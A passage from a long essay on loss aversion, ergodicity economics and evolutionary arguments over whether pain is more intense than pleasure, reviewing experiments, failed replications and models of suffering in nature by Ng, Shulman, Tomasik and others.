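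A standard example is a coin toss that raises wealth by 50 percent on heads and cuts it by 40 percent on tails. Average wealth grows by 5 percent per toss, but typical wealth shrinks by about 5 percent. The population that either doubles or falls to a third typically declines for the same reason.

Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that, for a multiplicative bet like this one, maximizing growth gives the same answers as valuing wealth by its logarithm. The two theories differ when wins and losses add fixed sums to wealth instead of multiplying it. A growth maximizer should then look only at the average. Under standard theories, a person's attitude to risk should stay about the same in both settings.

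In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this with 18 participants in Copenhagen. Each participant came on two days and received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) at the start of each day. They first watched a series of images, each of which added or subtracted a fixed sum on one day and multiplied their total by a fixed factor on the other. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each an even chance between two of the images. They didn't see the outcomes, but at the end of the day the experimenters picked 10 of the chosen gambles at random and applied the results to their money.

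In 25 of the 312 choices, someone who looked only at averages would choose differently from someone who used logarithms. In those 25, participants made the logarithmic choice 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day and 49 percent on the additive day. The researchers also used all the choices to estimate the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which should be 0 for additive bets and 1 for multiplicative ones if people maximize growth. The most likely values were 0.15 for additive bets and 1.15 for multiplicative ones. Every participant was closer to the growth-maximizing pattern than to having the same risk aversion on both days.

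The same people shifted by almost exactly the predicted amount, which is impressive. The additive result fits the prediction less well. On the choices that separate the two rules, a growth maximizer should have clearly favored the higher average, but the participants split about evenly. The sample of eighteen people is also small for such a large claim.

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) argues that the task was harder on the multiplicative day. People tend to avoid gambles whose odds they can't work out, and most people find multiplied changes harder to judge than added ones. This might make them more cautious even if they aren't trying to maximize growth. It doesn't obviously explain why the shift should be so close to 1, but with 18 participants this could be partly luck.

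They also object that the experimenters replaced sequences that would have ended below zero or above 4,000 kroner, so the gambles were not fully additive or multiplicative, and that loss aversion could play no role because no participant could leave owing money. That last objection depends on the reference point. A participant who already thought of the 1,000 kroner as their own could feel that leaving with 600 was a loss. The experiment tested how caution changes with the type of bet and didn't explain why people refuse small bets outside the laboratory. Under Peters's theory, a person should accept a single bet with fixed sums whenever the average is favorable.

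Doctor and his co-authors also give an example in which the option with the higher average growth rate is one that no one would choose. Suppose you have $10,000 and three rounds to play. Option A cuts your wealth to a thousandth in every round. Option B multiplies it by 10, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance per round that it multiplies it by 10 to the power −200,000. More than 99.9 percent of the time, B leaves you with $10 million, while A always leaves you with a thousandth of a cent. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because it loses 3 powers of ten per round and B loses 19 on average. The growth rate describes results over a very long run, and three rounds are far too few for B's disaster to be likely.

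Peters's theory is about one person's money, and a lineage whose members each face their own risks grows differently. Collins simulated the same coin toss with children instead of dollars, and when every child tossed its own coin, the population grew by about 5 percent per generation. Natural selection would then favor people who accept the bet, although it would be foolish for any of them to keep betting their savings on it.

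### Mating motives and a failed replication

If loss aversion is an evolved response to danger, it might weaken when the main opportunity is to find a mate. Li and colleagues reasoned that men in particular could gain from taking risks when competing for partners, and tested this in three experiments with 170, 113 and 211 students.

Some participants read a story of about 800 words that had them imagine a romantic day with someone attractive. Others imagined something dull, such as looking for a household item or tidying a desk. In the first experiment, they stated how much they would pay to improve parts of their lives, such as their status or safety, or to stop them from getting worse. In the other two, they rated how happy or unhappy they would be to gain or lose sums of money. After the romantic story, men no longer gave more weight to losses than to gains, and in the third experiment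 they gave significantly more weight to gains. Women showed no significant change. A story about an intruder in the house made both sexes more loss averse.

If these results hold up, they would mean that the weight of losses depends on what a person is currently trying to do. But the groups were small. The second experiment divided 113 students among eight groups, about 14 in each. All the money was hypothetical, and the last two experiments measured predicted happiness, so they didn't test whether anyone would accept a bet.

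In *Romance, Risk, and Replication*, Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues (2015) examined the wider research on whether romantic stories and pictures influence spending and risk-taking. They found signs that researchers had left negative results unpublished or tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. They also ran eight replications with more than 1,600 participants in total, and all eight failed. One was a preregistered repeat of Li's work. It had 650 participants, of whom 222 received the romantic prompt and 222 a control, and the prompt had no effect on loss aversion.

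Some of the original researchers replied that the replications had included older and non-heterosexual participants. Shanks and Vadillo (2019), in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, reanalyzed the data from the 444 people in the two groups and found no effect in either sex at any age. They add that, by the original researchers' own analysis, the published studies had on average only a 37 percent chance of detecting the effects they tested for, yet nearly all reported finding them. The claim that romance removes men's loss aversion therefore has very little support left.

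### Predicted and experienced losses

Someone who demands $200 to risk $100 may expect losing to hurt twice as much as winning would please, but the choice alone doesn't show this. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2018) uses "loss-averse behavior" for decisions that fit prospect theory. The term leaves open what produces those decisions.

People's reports of how strongly they feel about losses and gains depend on how they are asked. McGraw and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, asked participants whether losing or gaining $50 would affect them more, and most chose the loss. The difference did not appear when participants rated gains and losses on a single scale from unhappy to happy, without comparing them directly. A likely reason is that people judge a loss against other losses and a gain against other gains, so "very unhappy"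 and "very happy" may stand for feelings of different strengths. This is a serious problem for any claim that pain is a certain number of times stronger than pleasure, because the ratio needs a unit that applies to both.

The asymmetry also depends on the amount. Harinck and colleagues (2007) asked people how they would feel about gaining or losing various sums, and reported that for small amounts, people expected gains to affect them more than equal losses. Logarithmic growth can make the asymmetry between losses and gains very small, but it can't reverse it.

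There is better evidence that feelings play some part in these choices. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) proposes that the reference point is whatever a person gets by refusing the gamble, and that this sure option can feel good or bad. Those feelings help predict who is loss averse and who is gain seeking. In a 2009 experiment by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, participants whose skin conductance rose more for losses than for gains tended to be more loss averse in their choices. Both this difference in skin conductance and loss aversion fell when participants tried to think like a trader who makes many such decisions. But as in the card game with good and bad decks, skin conductance doesn't show how anyone felt.

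*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer et al., 2006) compared how people predicted they would feel after gambling with how they reported feeling afterward. Participants expected a loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but when they lost, it bothered them less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain the loss away and overestimated how long they would dwell on it. The study used a laboratory game, and losing the rent money might feel as bad as people expect. But a mistaken forecast is enough to make someone refuse a small bet, even if losing $100 would affect them no more strongly than winning it.

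## The argument that deadly injury must hurt more than sex pleases

People who think that pain is stronger than pleasure usually have extremes in mind, such as burning to death, rather than the loss of $100. The best-known evolutionary explanation for a difference at the extremes comes from *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012), a short essay about how much pleasure or pain a unit of energy could yield in computing hardware built to produce one or the other. Shulman expected the amounts to be equal, and he warned that human experience may mislead us about which intensities are possible. He wrote that an orgasm may be less pleasant for humans than a deadly injury is painful, because death reduces reproductive success far more than a single sexual act increases it.

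In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) uses this comparison to explain why the worst experiences seem stronger than the best. Most people, Tomasik writes, would not accept torture in exchange for an equal number of minutes of any emotional experience. The worst single event for an organism is to lose all its future reproduction at once, while the best is some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a quick gain in power or status that may help it win mates.

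### The size of single events

Neither writer lays the argument out formally, but it needs three premises:

1. The worst single event in an animal's life lowers its expected number of offspring by more than the best single event raises it.
2. Natural selection made motives stronger where more offspring were at stake.
3. Pain is the motive for avoiding losses, pleasure is the motive for seeking gains, and a stronger motive is a more intense feeling.

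If all three are true, the worst pains of evolved animals are more intense than their greatest pleasures.

The claim about offspring requires only ordinary averages, like the earlier comparison between a risk of death and a meal, so the argument does not depend on geometric means or bet-hedging. If an animal expects 4 more offspring and one mating adds 0.05 to that number, a fatal injury removes 80 times as many expected offspring as the mating adds.

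The ratio of 80 is too high for most injuries, though. Pain can't help an animal whose wound is certain to kill it, but it can help if the wound kills one in ten of the animals that ignore it and none of those that rest. Ignoring the wound then reduces an animal's expected offspring by 0.4, which is still as much as eight matings add.

Bet-hedging would widen the gap only for deaths in disasters that kill many members of a lineage at once, and only if such disasters were common enough and careful animals survived them more often. For a disaster that kills 90 percent of the carriers, the weight that McNamara and colleagues calculated for each death would raise the ratio from 80 to about 205. But a bite or a fall usually kills one animal at a time, so it gets almost no extra weight. If bet-hedging explained intense pain, we might expect a broken leg to hurt more in a flood than in a fight,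 which seems unlikely.

### Animals that win big

Some animals can gain more than they can lose. Suppose a stag expects to father 4 calves but would father 40 if he won control of a group of females. He would gain 36 calves by doing so and lose 4 by dying.

Magnus Vinding considers this objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022). He replies that fathering so many young takes continual effort, while death is a single event. At 0.05 calves per mating, the stag would need 800 matings to father 40 calves, and dying at the start would prevent all 40.

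This is a good reply if the unit of comparison is one mating, but a single fight may decide which stag controls the females. Winning would then add 36 calves in one event, and Tomasik himself lists a quick rise in status among the best things that can happen to an organism. Death is the smaller event before the fight, and becomes the larger one again after the stag wins, because he then has 40 calves to lose. Vinding accepts that counterarguments limit how large the asymmetry is likely to be.

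Short-lived animals are a harder case for the argument. Suppose an adult insect has a 10 percent chance of finding a mate before it dies, and would leave 50 offspring if it found one. Its expected number of offspring is 5, so dying would reduce that number by 5 and finding a mate would raise it by 45. By the argument's logic, such an insect should feel more pleasure at finding a mate than pain at a deadly wound, if it feels anything.

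A little evidence points in that direction. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) thinks it plausible that adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and spend the time mating, suffer little from injuries to limbs they will hardly need. He also mentions reports that praying mantises went on feeding or mating despite severe injuries. Most of these reports are anecdotes, and the mantises may have felt pain and suppressed it. Still, the comparison between death and sex clearly depends on how an animal lives. It works best for animals such as humans, which can expect many more chances to reproduce if they survive today.

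### Other explanations for weak pleasures

The argument also assumes that animals pursue gains for the sake of pleasure. Vinding suggests that cravings could motivate them instead. Hunger drives an animal to eat, sexual frustration drives it to seek a mate, and success brings relief. The desire to escape death might well be stronger than the desire for a mate, but both would be unpleasant states that the animal wants to end, so we could infer nothing about pleasure from the difference in their strength. Some followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus go further and hold that the complete absence of pain is the greatest pleasure. That view does not easily explain pleasures that nobody was craving, such as hearing an unexpected piece of music.

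Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a different explanation for why lasting joy is so hard to produce. He imagines building an agent that learns from rewards, and he asks which errors in those rewards would do the most harm. An agent wrongly penalized for a harmless action will avoid it and usually lose little, but an agent wrongly given a high reward for a useless action will keep repeating it. An animal that found one edible plant disgusting could eat the others, but an animal that enjoyed licking pebbles more than eating would starve.

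In Christiano's view, animals therefore had to evolve safeguards against easy ways of getting pleasure, and boredom may be one such safeguard. They had much less need for safeguards against easy ways of feeling pain. Gloor makes the related point that an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, while one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

Christiano thinks that the comparison between death and sex is part of the truth, but that his own explanation matters at least as much. If only the size of events mattered, a very large gain could bring very intense and lasting pleasure. On Christiano's account, even that pleasure should fade if the animal could learn to trigger it without the gain. His account also has an exception, because wrongly penalizing the only way to get something essential does serious harm, as when an animal finds all mating painful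 and leaves no descendants.

### Stronger peaks and the total balance

Even if the worst pain is far stronger than the best pleasure, an animal may have more enjoyment than suffering over its life, because the totals also depend on how often each feeling occurs and how long it lasts. If feelings can be added up by multiplying intensity by duration, an hour of pain at an intensity of 80 comes to 80 units, while 1,000 hours of mild contentment at 0.1 come to 100.

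The researcher Katja Grace points out that the comparison also depends on the reference point. An animal that meets a snake may get bitten or may get away. The difference in value between these outcomes is the same whether it is counted as a gain from getting away or a loss from being bitten. One can call the bite a great loss and the escape nothing special only by measuring both from some reference point.

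Suppose an animal will have 100 units of future reproduction if it survives the morning, and there is a 1 percent chance that a snake kills it first. Its expected future reproduction is 99 units.

| Reference point | Value of surviving | Value of dying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death (0 units) | +100 | 0 | +99 |
| What the animal can expect (99 units) | +1 | −99 | 0 |
| Survival (100 units) | 0 | −100 | −1 |

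The difference between living and dying is 100 units in every row, so the animal has the same reason to avoid the snake in each. But the balance of good and bad changes from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Grace thinks the most natural reference point is roughly what an animal can normally expect. A 1 percent chance of −99 and a 99 percent chance of +1 then cancel exactly. The worst outcome is 99 times as large as the best, as Shulman's comparison would suggest, but the best is 99 times as likely. Grace's objection is therefore compatible with the claim about peaks, but it undermines a further claim that people often attach to that one, that suffering must exceed enjoyment in nature.

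The argument's weak point is that feelings don't follow expectations very closely. Grace notes that a visit to the dentist can be traumatic even when the patient has planned it for months and it goes better than expected. Perhaps evolution set the reference point by what was normal for our ancestors. People have since changed their surroundings mostly in ways they like, so the balance might now favor joy. Grace is also unsure whether the calculation should include animals that die almost at once, which in many species is nearly all of them.

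### Ng's model of suffering in nature

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already tried to estimate the total balance of suffering and enjoyment. He proposed a science of how well animals' lives go, measured by enjoyment minus suffering. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs in one spawning and an eastern oyster at least half a million. If the population is stable, only about one of the daughters a mother produces in her lifetime survives to replace her. Most of the other young starve or are eaten, and Ng thought it hard to imagine that such lives contain more enjoyment than suffering.

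Ng supported this conclusion with a model of why failure feels bad, when evolution could have motivated animals with a little enjoyment for failure and a lot for success. He argued that feelings use energy and tissue, and that each further unit of enjoyment or suffering probably uses more than the last. A moderate reward for success and a moderate punishment for failure then use less in total than a reward twice as large. Feeling neutral uses the least, which provides the reference point that reproduction alone doesn't supply.

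In the model, n animals fail for each one that reproduces. The successful animal gets enjoyment E at a cost C_E, and each failing animal gets suffering S at a cost C_S. The same function f turns cost into feeling in both cases:

E = f(C_E) and S = f(C_S)

Ng assumed that f is concave, meaning that each extra unit of cost yields less additional feeling. What motivates an animal is the whole difference between succeeding and failing, E + S. Selection makes this difference as large as possible for a fixed total cost, C_E + nC_S. The best division of the cost satisfies

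n × f′(C_E) = f′(C_S)

where f′ is the extra feeling from one more unit of cost. A unit of suffering is expensive because n animals have to bear its cost, so the last unit spent on it must yield n times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment. With a concave function, this happens only if less goes to suffering. When most animals fail, each failing animal therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys.

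This reverses Shulman's asymmetry for species such as oysters. Shulman considers how much a single event raises or lowers reproduction, while Ng's model has only complete success and complete failure, and how often each occurs determines how intense the feelings are. If failure is rarer than success, Ng's model, like Shulman's argument, makes suffering the stronger feeling.

Ng then argued from a diagram that the failing animals' total suffering, nS, must still exceed E. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

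### The step that changed the conclusion

Wild Animal Initiative's *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019) tells how Zach Freitas-Groff, a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, noticed an error in Ng's work and joined him to revise it. The error lay in the last step. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, start from the same condition, which gives n = f′(C_S)/f′(C_E). Putting this into the claim that nS is greater than E turns the claim into

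f(C_S) × f′(C_S) > f(C_E) × f′(C_E)

Each side of the inequality is half the slope of f². Since C_S is smaller than C_E when n is greater than 1, the inequality is sure to hold if the slope of f² falls as cost rises. So f² has to be concave, but Ng had assumed only that f is.

The difference matters because the squares of many concave functions aren't concave. The table shows three concave functions for a species in which ten animals fail for each one that succeeds.

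| Feeling produced by cost C | Suffering of each failing animal, as a multiple of E | Suffering of all ten, as a multiple of E |
|---|---|---|
| C^(1/4) | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| C^(1/2) | 0.1 | 1 |
| C^(3/4) | 0.001 | 0.01 |

When more animals fail, more of them suffer, but each evolves to suffer less. Ng had assumed that the second effect was always smaller. With the square root, C^(1/2), the two effects cancel exactly for any n. If one animal fails for every 99 that succeed, it suffers 99 times as much as each of the others enjoys, the same numbers as in Grace's balance.

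Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic function, partly because perception often works that way. People notice the difference between lines of 100 and 110 centimeters about as easily as between lines of 10 and 11. They set f(C) = ln(αC + 1), where α is a constant, and give each animal an average budget M for producing feelings. With α = 1, ten failures per success and a budget of 1, the ten failing animals have a total suffering of 0.95 and the successful one has an enjoyment of 2.40. With a budget of 2, total suffering rises to 5.0, which exceeds the successful animal's enjoyment of 2.8. A larger budget might correspond to more intense experience, in which case suffering would be more likely to exceed enjoyment in animals with rich feelings. But Groff and Ng warn that larger brains may also need more resources to produce the same feeling, which would make α smaller.

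They conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate in nature. They add that this result is consistent with people's loss aversion, because even if suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce, an apparent loss in the wild threatens survival more often than an equal gain secures it.

The correction removes a reason for pessimism, but it does not justify optimism. Gloor criticizes inferring from the model that evolution must have softened any suffering that is common and hard to avoid. Sea turtles have hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor may need its flippers for 50 to 80 years. Its ancestors all survived to breed, so selection would have favored young turtles that learned from pain, and selection could not have removed that pain only from the ones that birds were about to eat.

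Hunger is another problem for the inference. An animal has to keep looking for food however often it is hungry, so its hunger can't fade just because it is common. A model of efficient investment also doesn't fit arthritis in old animals, because their suffering has little effect on reproduction and selection therefore acts on it only weakly. Groff himself has said that this kind of argument deserves relatively little weight. Observing how particular animals live and die would probably reveal more than choosing between C^(1/2) and C^(3/4), since nobody has measured the burden that a unit of suffering places on an animal.

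### An accident of evolution or a lasting difference

Shulman used the comparison between death and sex to argue for optimism about what is possible. If pain is stronger than pleasure because of what happened to our ancestors, the difference is an accident of our history that other minds needn't share. He saw nothing problematic in the idea of pleasures so intense that combining them with great pains would be satisfying overall. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, his essay introduced the words "hedonium", for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium", for the equivalent with pain.

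Tomasik finds it plausible that a mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst pains. Pain and pleasure both hold an animal's attention, and it learns from both what to do next time. An animal can want a pleasure to continue just as it can want a pain to stop. The hormones and bodily changes involved are less obviously symmetrical. Tomasik also describes a simple artificial agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 counts as neutral, a reward of 0.7 can make up for one of 0.3. If 1 counts as neutral, almost everything the agent experiences is suffering. As with Grace's snake, the balance of pleasure and suffering depends on a reference point that can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

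Knutsson (2017) objects that Shulman never defines a unit of pleasure or pain, though he doesn't dispute that someone could create beings with greater pleasures and pains than ours. Without such units, asking whether a joule of energy yields more pleasure or pain is like asking whether it yields more fear or pride. Shulman wrote that pleasure and pain seem symmetrical if we measure them by agents' choices or by the amount of neural activity, but Knutsson replies that counting neurons helps only if we already know which pleasure and which pain are equal in quantity. *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain to Animal Welfare* (2014) goes further and argues from neuroscience that the two are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. That would also be a problem for the claim that pain is stronger, which needs a common measure.

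Knutsson adds that energy efficiency differs from intensity. A machine could produce a great amount of pleasure as many mild feelings, so pleasure and pain could be produced equally efficiently even if some pains were far more intense than any pleasure. Shulman's expectation about energy therefore doesn't settle how good the best experiences could be.

Vinding doubts that the asymmetry would disappear in future minds. If intense suffering helped animals compete, it might also help their successors, including artificial ones. This concern is fair for minds that arise through competition, but weaker for minds that someone designs to be happy.

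Vinding's main reply is about ethics. Some people argue that we shouldn't trust our sense that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, because evolution skewed our feelings toward the negative. Vinding answers that evolution also gave us a strong attachment to staying alive, which may bias us toward thinking that happiness can make up for suffering. He adds that few of us have come close to the worst possible pain, so our limited experience could mislead us in either direction. He also asks who would find Shulman's combination of pleasures and pains satisfying, since someone in agony may insist that nothing could make up for it.

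Explaining why strong pain evolved doesn't make it weaker. If Shulman is right about humans, torture is more intense than any pleasure we can have, and the explanation is only a reason not to assume the same of every possible mind. People who agree about intensity can also still disagree morally. Tomasik imagines a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, with the torture and the bliss as symmetrical as possible. He would not press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he has no survey to support this.

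## Whether equal caution requires equal pain

Shulman's comparison of deadly injury with sex supports a conclusion about feelings only if stronger motives come with more intense feelings. A thought experiment about two simple animals, Dolores and Mildred, tests that premise. A reader posed the thought experiment to Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim, who have a background in evolutionary biology and study how much pain animals can feel.

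Each animal feels pain only when she is about to starve. Dolores's pain is severe, but not enough to stop her from finding food. Mildred's is mild, but she feels nothing else, so it is enough to make her put food first. They search equally hard, take the same risks and leave the same number of offspring. Their lineages therefore have the same fitness, whether we use the arithmetic or the geometric mean. Natural selection can't favor either animal unless severe pain affects fitness in some other way.

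If Dolores were so absorbed by her pain that she forgot to drink, Mildred would forget too, because even a mild pain absorbs a person's attention when nothing else competes for it.

So equal caution doesn't, in principle, require equal pain. The claim that it does in real animals needs a further premise about how brains produce responses to danger.

### The same choices from different values

Suppose an animal gives an injury a value of −10, an uneventful hour 0 and a meal 1. If p is the chance of getting injured instead of fed, the animal should go looking for the meal when

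−10p + 1 × (1 − p) > 0

This holds when p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If we multiply the values by 100, they become −1000, 0 and 100. The condition becomes −1000p + 100(1 − p) > 0, which also holds when p is below 1/11. In general, we can replace every value v with av + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The average value m of each option becomes am + b, so the best option stays the best.

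Real animals choose less consistently than this. A common model gives the probability of choosing the better of two options as 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d is the difference in value and τ is the amount of noise in the choice. If d and τ are both 1, the animal chooses the better option 73 percent of the time. If d is 100 and τ is still 1, it practically always does, but if τ is also 100, the figure is 73 percent again. If one animal chooses more decisively than another, an observer can't tell whether the first has larger values or less noise.

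Multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't change their ratio, so an injury is still ten times as far from zero as a meal. Shulman's claim is about such a ratio, so the multiplication doesn't affect it. But, as with Grace's snake, the ratio depends on where zero is, and adding a constant to every value changes the ratio without changing the choices. The ratio also reflects how strong the feelings are only if feelings are proportional to values, and one of two equally strong feelings might have more influence on behavior.

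Adding a constant can change behavior when the animal's choices affect how long it lives. Suppose every day has a value of −1 and death brings no further value. An animal that maximizes its total value would die at once. If we add 2 to each day's value, it would live as long as possible. Multiplying all the values by a positive number never changes which choice is best, so even an animal's efforts to stay alive don't reveal how intense its feelings are.

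Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in the mind, can object that relabeling numbers doesn't change any feelings. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert on a robot whose scale of feelings is shifted so that every feeling counts as positive. If its behavior stays the same, the injured robot still yells for help, so the pain doesn't seem to have gone away. On this view, Dolores and Mildred can feel different pain only if their brains work differently, for instance in how much attention the pain takes up. Such a difference is quite possible in two animals that behave alike, and selection would act on it only if it affected their reproduction.

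### Infinite losses and finite pain

A fatal loss need not cause unlimited pain, even though the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The logarithm here describes the growth of a lineage, and one animal's death rarely ends a lineage. Even if pain followed the logarithm of an animal's own chance of surviving, it would be unlimited only when death was certain and pain could no longer help the animal.

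| Chance of dying | Size of the logarithm of the chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 |
| 100% | unbounded |

Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, which limits how strong a signal can get. A limited signal can still give avoiding a danger absolute priority. If an animal's other motives never add up to more than 5, a signal of 6 will always outweigh them.

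The pain of dying also varies far more than the reproductive loss does. Tomasik points out that burning to death feels much worse than freezing to death, which feels much worse than dying of a heart attack in the night, although the loss of future reproduction is similar. This is probably because fire does enormous damage in a few seconds, while cold harms the body slowly and people sometimes had to hunt in the snow. Breathing pure nitrogen is painless for humans but painful for burrowing mammals, whose ancestors more often ran out of oxygen. The intensity of pain seems to depend on which dangers were common and what an animal could do about them. Fear, which comes before the injury, probably does much to keep animals away from deadly situations.

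### Feelings as a measure of fitness

If feelings represent how much is at stake, that would connect caution to the intensity of feeling. Kozuch (2018), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, proposes that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience represents the average effect of that kind of event on an animal's fitness. On this view, copulation can be very pleasant every time, even though most copulations produce no offspring, because a few raise fitness enormously.

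The argument starts from the observation that pain makes an animal avoid whatever caused it, and stronger pain makes it do so more. An animal that felt a scratch too intensely might refuse to crawl through a thicket to a meal it badly needed, while one that felt milder pain would reach the meal. Selection should therefore tend to match the intensity of each feeling to the importance of the event that caused it.

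Kozuch finds this pattern in familiar cases. An orgasm is much more pleasant than a morsel of food, and a blow to the testicles is much worse than a scratch from a thorn. Childbirth, vaccination and migraine don't fit. Kozuch replies that vaccines are too recent for evolution to have adjusted to them, that the baby's head barely fits through the birth canal and injures the mother, and that a migraine may be the brain mistaking something harmless for a head injury. Each reply is plausible, but together they make the theory difficult to test. Kozuch claims only that there is selective pressure toward a match, and would be surprised by a close one. We can't use so weak a claim to work out how bad a particular pain must be from the harm it warns of.

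The thicket example also depends on holding the animal's other feelings fixed. If the scratch is worth −1 and the meal +5, the animal goes through the thicket. If the scratch is worth −10 instead, it stays hungry, but if the meal is then worth +50, it goes through again. The argument therefore limits how much a scratch can hurt compared with how good a meal feels, which gives Shulman's ratio some support. It doesn't show whether the animal's feelings are faint or extreme overall.

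Selection could also have made a careless animal more cautious by changing its motives directly. Kozuch mentions addicts who strongly want a drug they find unpleasant, and genetically altered mice in which a reward produced more motivation without more pleasure. Kozuch treats these as malfunctions, perhaps rightly, but they show that a brain can strengthen a motive without strengthening the feeling that normally goes with it.

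### Competition between motives

An animal has to weigh hunger against the risk of meeting a predator, and feelings may give it a single scale for comparing the two. The research organization Rethink Priorities describes this as a common currency for decisions. In an experiment that Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel published in 2009, hermit crabs that received electric shocks were more likely to abandon a poor shell than a good one, as we would expect if they weighed the shock against the value of the shell.

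If feelings are a common currency for comparing needs, urgent needs should feel stronger than trivial ones in the same animal. But even the strongest feeling doesn't have to be intense, because an animal can rank ten threats from 0.1 to 1 instead of from 1 to 10. Alonso and Schuck-Paim distinguish the range of a scale (how intense its strongest feeling is) from its resolution (how many levels the animal can tell apart). An animal that needs to distinguish more threats could evolve either a wider range or a finer resolution.

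Noise is one reason selection might favor a wider range. Suppose two signals each carry random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the signals differ by 0.1, the weaker one will appear stronger about 44 percent of the time. If they differ by 1, it will do so only about 8 percent of the time. But evolution could also have reduced the noise. And the claim that stronger nerve signals make feelings more intense is part of what has to be shown.

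Rethink Priorities argues that evolution rules out animals whose feelings are all barely noticeable, because such feelings would motivate them poorly, and animals whose feelings are always extreme, because they would be too distracted to make good decisions. A critic can reply to the first point that faint feelings would be enough to motivate an insect if all its feelings were faint. Rethink Priorities answers that extreme motivation to avoid a mild pain would normally seem pathological, and that anyone who separates motivation from intensity needs to explain how evolution separated them. I find this answer weaker than the argument against constant extremes. A person who goes to any length to avoid a mild pain seems ill because they have stronger feelings that should take priority, but Mildred has no stronger feelings.

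### Pain that stops deliberation

Some dangers leave an animal no time to weigh its options. Alonso and Schuck-Paim suggest that intense pain may have evolved because it reliably makes an animal stop feeding, mating or defending its territory. If so, pain should be most intense where hesitating is most dangerous.

Burns fit that prediction fairly well, but other evidence doesn't. The fastest protective movements are reflexes, and a person can pull a hand back from a hot stove before feeling any pain. Nesse and Schulkin (2019) also report in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* that endorphins, the body's own opioids, reduce sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when an animal has to act despite its injuries. If the main purpose of intense pain were to override other motives, it would be odd for the body to reduce pain when danger is severe.

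After an escape, strong pain can keep an injured animal still while it heals. But a fast reaction no longer matters by then, so steady mild pain might work just as well if nothing else competed with it. Alonso and Schuck-Paim themselves point out that mild feelings with a low threshold, or mechanisms without feeling, could also trigger a powerful reaction.

They also suggest that intense pain could help an animal learn how dangerous different things are. An animal that found a bruise and a broken leg equally unpleasant would learn to avoid both to the same degree. This benefit should be greatest in long-lived animals that can change their behavior, since an animal that dies the next day has little use for the lesson. The two pains must again differ, but a fine scale could provide that difference as well as a wide one.

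### Intensity as a by-product or an accident

Perhaps selection never acted on extreme pain directly. Another reader suggested to Alonso and Schuck-Paim that the cells that detect damage may send stronger signals when there is more damage. Extreme damage would then cause extreme pain, even if pain above a certain intensity gave no further benefit. Many animals with such injuries die anyway, so there would be little selection against the excess pain.

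This explanation predicts that pain follows the amount and speed of tissue damage more closely than the effect on reproduction. It accounts for the difference between burning and freezing, and for painless deaths in which no damage detector responds. It doesn't explain migraines, or why endorphins can make a serious wound hurt less than a minor one. Nesse and Schulkin add that a person who is very sensitive to heat may be quite insensitive to pressure, so the body doesn't seem to have a single setting that converts damage into pain. Alonso and Schuck-Paim are sympathetic to the by-product explanation, but note that a signal that grows with the damage could itself be useful, because worse damage needs a more urgent response.

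The reader who invented Dolores and Mildred suggested that once pain is strong enough to make an animal act, extra intensity may make no difference to its survival. Intensity could then drift upward by chance and stay there, much as humans ended up with protruding chins. If this is right, two species that face the same dangers and behave the same way could feel very different amounts of pain, and we couldn't infer the intensity of their pain from the dangers they face.

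According to Nesse and Schulkin, genes account for about 40 percent of the variation in people's sensitivity to pain, and some gene variants cause two- to threefold differences. This hints that reproduction may not depend closely on having exactly the right sensitivity, since selection might otherwise have removed more of the variation. But variation can also persist because different sensitivities suit different environments, and Nesse and Schulkin take the variation to mean that selection can act on pain.

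### What intense pain costs

Alonso and Schuck-Paim accept that drift is possible but don't think it should be the default assumption, because they expect intense feelings to have disadvantages. They describe a strong feeling as a whole-body state that changes hormones, attention and behavior. If it lasts, it can interfere with feeding, reproduction and the immune system, and studies of several kinds of animals have linked long periods of distress to slower growth. Very intense feelings may also require more elaborate brain circuits, which could be hard for an animal with a small nervous system to support.

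Alonso and Schuck-Paim acknowledge that this evidence doesn't directly show how much extreme pain harms an animal. The harm comes mostly from prolonged distress, and an animal might feel a few minutes of agony without much lasting effect. It is also unclear whether worse feelings need more energy, and they don't claim this as a general rule.

The writer who invented Dolores and Mildred replied that such costs hardly matter when death is near. An animal about to starve loses little if pain distracts her from grooming or courtship. This is persuasive about distraction, because little else is worth doing in an emergency. But Mildred survives too, so the huge value of surviving cancels out when the two are compared. The remaining difference is the small extra cost of Dolores's pain, and selection can act on small costs.

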